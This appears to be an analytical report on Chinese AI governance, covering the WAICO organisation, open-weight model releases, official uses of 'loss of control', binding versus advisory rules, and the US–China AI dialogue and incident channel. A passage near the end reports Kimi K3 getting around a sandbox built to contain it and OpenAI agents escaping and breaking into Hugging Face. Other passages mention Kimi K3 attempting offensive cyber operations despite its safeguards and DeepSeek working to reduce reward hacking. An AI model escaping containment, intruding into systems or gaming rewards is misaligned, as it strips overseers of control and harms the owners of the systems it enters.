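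States sometimes accept inspection by treaty, and agreeing to it is itself an exercise of sovereignty. Several people Graylin met in Shanghai told him, unprompted, that they supported an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Speakers at a session there on cooperation over highly general AI made a less demanding proposal, under which countries could keep their own laws but use the same vocabulary for incidents and the same format for reports, and recognise each other's tests. Their precedent was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules to prevent naval collisions even though they did not trust each other.

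These proposals show that some Chinese specialists see no contradiction between national control and international checks, but they do not commit the government. Even with a shared test, China might examine its own models and report only the results, which would be useful but fall well short of inspection. China also did not join the 2024 Seoul ministerial statement, which went further on outside evaluation than any other summit text.

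Ma Xinmin, the legal adviser to China's foreign ministry, gave an official view of these tensions in a speech to the Chinese Society of International Law. A newsletter published it with the Chinese text in Geopolitechs' *Legal adviser of China's foreign ministry*, the day before the first US–China talks on AI in May 2024. Ma named four contests that countries need to handle in a balanced way:

- who leads global governance
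- which approach to regulation prevails
- data sovereignty against data sharing
- AI development, national security and the protection of human rights.

In the newsletter's headline, these battles are "between the West and the East", but Ma named no such sides in the published passage and mainly argued for balance. He accepted that development, security and rights can conflict, which is more candid than most Chinese diplomacy on AI. But he did not explain how to balance them, and he referred to severe risk only as "unpredictable global risks". The only security on his list is national security, which each state defines for itself. An AI system that escaped human control could threaten every country, including those whose governments had judged the risk acceptable.

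### Open-weight models

The conflict is most concrete when Chinese companies release their best models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, launched Kimi K3 on the day Wang Yi signed the WAICO agreement, and it published the model's weights on 27 July. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, compares WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up to lend to developing countries. The bank offered finance, and the paper argues that WAICO mainly offers access to models. Much of that access already exists. Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

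Open weights appeal to governments that care about sovereignty because a ministry that has the weights can run a model on its own computers, keep its data in the country and continue using the model if relations with the supplier break down. For the same reason, nobody can recall a model that proves dangerous. People can modify the files and pass them on, and neither the developer nor a regulator can see where they have gone. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, adds that tests for dangerous capabilities are unreliable, so a regulator may wrongly clear a model that then spreads around the world.

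There is already some evidence of risk. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) cites a joint analysis by the American and British governments, which found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The analysis also rated recent Chinese models as significantly behind the best American ones in offensive cyber capability.

One defence of open release relies on that gap. Closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones, so their developers should meet new dangers first and have time to warn others, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. This argument concerns AI takeover, and the newsletter treats deliberate misuse as more troubling. Chinese experts have made a similar point about who will meet the dangers first to Graham Webster, who edits DigiChina. But six months is a short time for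 governments to agree on a response, and no one can recall weights that are already public, even after a warning.

An engineer at Zhipu, a Chinese developer, gave Cheung and Wang a different defence of releasing model weights, arguing that few people have the computers to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China's security. Many amateurs do lack them, but the argument is less reassuring about well-funded criminal groups or hostile states. Zhipu also benefits from releasing its weights.

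Chinese scholars have proposed regulating models according to how dangerous they are. Under a plan from Chen Bing of Nankai University, developers would register basic open-source technology with regulators. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and be subject to export controls, and companies would generally keep the most sensitive technology closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants the government to bar the release of weights that could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons.

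Policy has begun to move in this direction. The Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on their most advanced models, and China had new AI export controls by 29 October 2026. Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad wrote in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* that the controls do not mean the end of open-weight releases. Zhipu has also tried releasing its GLM-5.3 model in stages.

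Tiered release would reduce the conflict but not remove it. Xi's 2023 initiative gives countries an equal right to develop and use AI, which doesn't necessarily include a right to download every model. But if Beijing kept the strongest models at home, WAICO members would get the weaker ones, and China would be imposing some of the exclusivity that Zhou condemned in June. Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance openness and control. The two conflict in principle, because a country does not own a model outright if someone else can withdraw it.

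### Motives and effects

Many critics object less to WAICO's agenda than to what they think China wants from it. Basu, writing two months before WAICO was founded, called China's diplomacy at the UN and its capacity-building abroad "two sides of the same coin". In his account, the diplomacy makes China's state-centred approach to AI look legitimate, and the capacity-building increases its material power. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China wrote in the DigiChina forum that WAICO is a way to push the Global South onto China's "AI stack", meaning Chinese chips, cloud services and models that work together.

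Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing whom Cheung and Wang quote, supports part of this suspicion. He argues approvingly that countries using Chinese open models will naturally accept the standards and norms that come with them, which he calls "using technology to carry rules". He does not speak for the government, but his article shows that the idea appears in Chinese writing as well as in foreign criticism.

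Even if the critics are right about influence, China won't necessarily neglect frontier risk. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, argued in the same forum that credible global leadership requires China to engage with other countries' safety concerns, particularly in markets where it hopes to sell AI. Webster similarly argues that a cyber disaster traced to a Chinese model could turn foreign governments against China. The wish for influence could therefore lead Beijing either to release models quickly or to test them more carefully.

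There is less evidence about the effects of China's AI diplomacy. Basu found that developing countries used Chinese AI selectively and had not backed China's proposed institutions. The signatures in July make that judgement partly out of date, but governments can sign without ratifying, and members can still buy American models. Schaefer thinks WAICO's offer is more attractive than China's earlier attempts at technology governance, but she wants to see a broader range of countries join before she calls it a success.

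Graylin accepts the critics' view of China's intent but still recommends working with WAICO. He notes that its training, data and computing plans closely match Guterres's proposed Global Fund for AI. He suggests that Western governments seek observer status and help write WAICO's evaluation standards. He bases his case on WAICO's stated plans, which outsiders can check more easily than motives. WAICO's first substantial work programme should show whether members want to spend any of its money on testing models.

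## What Chinese officials mean by keeping AI under human control

On 17 July 2026, the day after Wang Yi signed the WAICO agreement, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must keep improving their measures to "forestall loss of control" over AI. This translation is used in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that warns of extinction from advanced AI. Xi also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, wrote in DigiChina's forum that this was Xi's first known reference to loss of control specific to AI. He had raised the danger in January at a Politburo study session, but about future technologies in general.

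Other Chinese officials had used similar language earlier. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council in 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to stop it at critical moments. OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that Premier Li Qiang warned in June 2026 that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments delayed regulation. It lists his examples as disrupted jobs, security threats and ethical lapses, so Li may have meant that societies would fail to cope with AI rather than that people would be unable to correct an AI system.

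Xi's Shanghai speech also distinguished "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). Inherent risks arise within AI systems, such as a model behaving unpredictably, while secondary risks come from their use, such as a criminal using a reliable model to write malware. Fu Cong, Zhang's successor at the UN, used the same terms at the Security Council on 23 September. Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control at the White House the next day, and again when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

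On 23 October, Wang told two American visitors, John Thornton of the Asia Society and the columnist Thomas Friedman, that China and the United States had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI's development under human control. This nearly repeated Xi's White House wording, but in Xinhua's account Wang spoke of guarding against "risks" in general and did not use Xi's more specific phrase, "loss of control".

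Wang also proposed that China and the United States "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", whereas in 2024 he had asked for the UN to lead. This is weak evidence of a new position, because he was speaking to Americans about cooperation with America, and his ministry had called the UN the main channel for AI governance less than a month earlier.

### Several kinds of control

Arcesati notes that the meaning of "controllable" varies widely in Chinese AI policy. Chinese officials have also spoken of control when discussing human decision-making and the danger of AI escaping its operators. The differences are clearest in what would count as a failure of control.

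| Kind of control | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Political control | A chatbot gives answers that the Party forbids |
| Cybersecurity | Attackers use an AI system to damage a power grid |
| Reliance on domestic technology | A foreign supplier cuts off chips or software |
| Human decision-making | A weapon fires without a person's approval |
| Prevention of loss of control | A model copies itself, gathers resources and resists correction |

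Xi Jinping's clearest commitment on AI to an American president came in November 2024, when he and Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment limits what people may delegate to a machine, but it does not make the machine's behaviour more predictable.

Analysts can easily read too much into the older slogan. *AI Safety in China #20*, from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, took an essay on national security as a sign of concern about loss of control because the essay's author wanted technology to be "safe, reliable, and controllable". But Sheehan found that leaders had mostly used those words about national security. Xi's phrase in July is better evidence of that concern because it refers directly to loss of control.

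The same official's warnings can combine several of these meanings. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that AI posed six main risks, including one to the security of the political regime, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). He also warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). An official with these worries has good reasons to want AI under control even if he never thinks about a model pursuing its own goals.

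### Competing readings of Xi's warning

Arcesati finds Xi's wording new but doubts that it shows concern about alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. This is partly because an essay published in the Party's leading theory journal the day before the speech suggested to her that the Party was moving towards a wider idea of human control, one that includes preserving human judgment and power in a world full of AI. A government with that aim might limit how much people defer to machines without funding research on whether a model is deceiving its developers.

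She sees the term "inherent risks" as a possible sign of the opposite, since it could reflect a worry about flaws in how models work. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, goes further in the Asia Society's essays on the Shanghai conference, arguing that Xi's distinction overlaps with the Western one between misalignment and misuse. The two overlap only partly, because a model that invents facts or leaks data also has an inherent flaw, and neither problem requires a loss of control.

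Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group focuses more on when Chinese leaders emphasize safety. While Chinese models lagged, she writes, decision-makers treated the safety of foundation models as a distant concern and thought regulating applications was enough. Leaders usually mentioned safety near the end of their remarks, but Xi gave it a prominent place in July, when Chinese models were approaching the frontier. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic, and whether action will follow.

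Her account fits the leadership better than it fits the regulators. In September 2024, the first safety framework produced under the CAC, the internet regulator, already described AI competing with humans for control. That was before DeepSeek released V3, the model that made foreign markets take Chinese AI seriously. Some Chinese experts and officials had evidently thought about the danger while China was still behind in AI, and the concern appeared in Xi's speeches later.

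Alvin Wang Graylin is the most sceptical of the Asia Society's contributors. People close to the regulators told him in Shanghai that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. He reported that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. He therefore expected proposals framed around loss of control to make little progress with Beijing, and recommended joint work against people who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks.

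Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, called Xi's reference to safety "groundbreaking". He thinks the Chinese idea of safety is beginning to widen beyond social stability, and he quotes a leading safety researcher who joked that Xi's comments "could have been written by me". Triolo and Graylin and colleagues disagree less than this suggests, because Graylin was mainly describing regulators and companies, while Triolo was describing research institutes. A country's group of safety researchers can grow even if their work hardly affects what its companies must do.

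MIRI's brief is the most hopeful and most selective of these readings. It was written to collect signs that China would coordinate on AI, so it leaves out evidence against that. Some of its strongest quotations come from scientists such as Zeng Yi, who said there was no practical way to make superintelligence safe enough, and Andrew Yao, who expects sufficiently intelligent models to deceive people. Both are leading figures in CnAISDA, but neither decides what Chinese companies may release. The official statements in the brief show that Beijing is willing to talk about the danger, which is useful for diplomacy, but they are weaker evidence of what Beijing requires at home.

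### What developers have to do

Chinese regulators have described loss of control in much more detail than Wang has. The 2024 framework says that future AI might obtain outside resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and seek power. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, added the possibility of a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, and a new principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to an expert commentary on the CAC's website, the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

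This is very close to what frontier safety researchers fear, and it answers part of Arcesati's doubt, because people working with China's main AI regulator understand loss of control in that sense. But the framework does not bind developers. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the framework's second version as a roadmap for standards, which makes it a guide to what regulators may later require.

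Chinese officials gave the issue more attention in September 2026, shortly before Xi went to Washington. Concordia AI led its 10 September brief with a warning from China's AI regulator about loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology. Its 23 September brief covered version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from the standards committee TC260. Such a framework creates no legal duty unless regulators write its contents into rules.

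The measures that bind developers mostly deal with other matters.

| Measure | Main concern | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | Prohibited, harmful or politically sensitive content | Binding |
| Rules on AI companions | Protection of users, including a ban on AI partners for minors | Binding |
| AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law | AI development and safety in general | Part of a law, but adds no new duties |
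| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Security flaws and "operational loss of control" | Instructions to developers, below the level of law |
| AI emergency-response standard | Procedures for AI incidents, with a brief mention of frontier risks | Advisory |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | A wide range of risks, including loss of control | Advisory |

Political attention to AI does not always lead to regulation. Legislators added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found no new legal requirement in it.

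The guidelines on agents are the closest that Chinese regulators have come to a practical rule about loss of control. Under them, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and the user keeps the final decision. The phrase "operational loss of control" appears there beside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities, which suggests that it mainly means an agent deleting the wrong files or ignoring an instruction, and only at the extreme a system seeking power. The same techniques could help with both problems, since a developer who can't stop a malfunctioning agent probably can't stop one that seeks power either.

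TC260's own research on agents has a similar emphasis. Its 90-page report identifies 11 security threats, mostly near-term, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* finds some concern about loss of control in the proposed limits on how independently agents can act. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh were more direct in their report for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, they pointed to loss of control as AI approaches superintelligence. As an expert report, however, it places no duties on developers.

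Chinese developers now face this danger in practice. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the sandbox (an isolated test environment) that Britain's AI Security Institute had built to contain it. In a more serious case a month earlier, agents from the American company OpenAI escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Concordia AI, which monitors frontier models, had found in the first quarter that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

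Some companies are responding. Concordia AI's October brief reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and that DeepSeek was working to reduce reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task properly. These steps suggest that Graylin's description of the laboratories may be going out of date, although outsiders can't judge from them how well the companies' models would behave.

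Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects Xi's speech to lead to more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies can publish. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's AI coordinator, said in August that China was speeding up research on broader AI legislation. For now, China still imposes only modest requirements on foundation models, as Lu described.

### The dialogue with the United States

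Beijing and Washington have now made loss of control a subject for negotiation. Officials held the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed to establish a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November.

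China's foreign ministry calls the two countries' talks the China–US AI Dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls them the Super Intelligence Dialogue. In the American account, which *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) also reports, Trump and Xi agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese name leaves room for ordinary uses of AI, while the American one seems to point to the most advanced systems. But if "super intelligence" is just a new label for AI, the American name is no narrower. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that Trump gave no definition when he described discussing the subject with Xi in November.

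It is also hard to tell from the names what the agenda will be. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people involved in the talks and set out possible topics in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The first is agreeing on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours amount to serious loss of control. The second is deciding which incidents governments must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report. Its examples are models that go out of control or escape. The third topic is broader and includes giving more countries a voice.

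This is hard to reconcile with Graylin's prediction that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to gain support. Two months after he made it, a Chinese state-linked outlet put the subject at the top of its list. The outlet has no authority to set policy, and agreeing to discuss a danger commits a government to little. But an official who thought of control only as censorship would have no use for a procedure for reporting escaped models.

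On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations that the US–China AI dialogue should protect both countries from AI risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that he expected the talks to cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight. China's public summary of the September agreement did not list either subject.

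Wang's ministry does not appear to lead the dialogue. China's commerce ministry announced the first session, and Bessent speaks for the American side. On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning told the reporter to ask the responsible Chinese department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Wang's statements may therefore be a better guide to how China presents the talks than to what its negotiators will accept.

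On 28 September a foreign journalist asked China's foreign ministry whether a two-country arrangement limited to safety and warnings meant that China had adopted the American approach. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), the spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that China had always wanted the UN to be the main channel and was also willing to talk to Washington. The two positions are compatible as long as the bilateral talks produce only warnings and definitions, but they would be harder to reconcile if China and the United States wrote rules together and then presented them to other countries.

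Analysts doubt that the incident channel is ready to use. The two governments have not said publicly who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche compared the channel with the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. He worries that without shared criteria one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American network, for example, officials in Washington would have to decide quickly whether anyone had sent it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the two sides could begin by exchanging limited, nonsensitive technical information, though he expects distrust to slow them down.

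A warning channel also depends on what each government knows about its own companies. Beijing cannot report an escaped model if the developer has kept quiet about it, so the channel would work better if developers were required to tell regulators. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would shift the talks from responding to accidents towards preventing them, and it would involve the domestic rules that both governments guard most closely.

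It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. The governments had announced no date by 17 November. When Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen two days later, they agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). BigGo Finance, a news aggregator, reported that they also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, but a phrase from an aggregator is weak evidence of a deal. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, so it is unlikely to accept the globally applicable rules Wang proposed in October.
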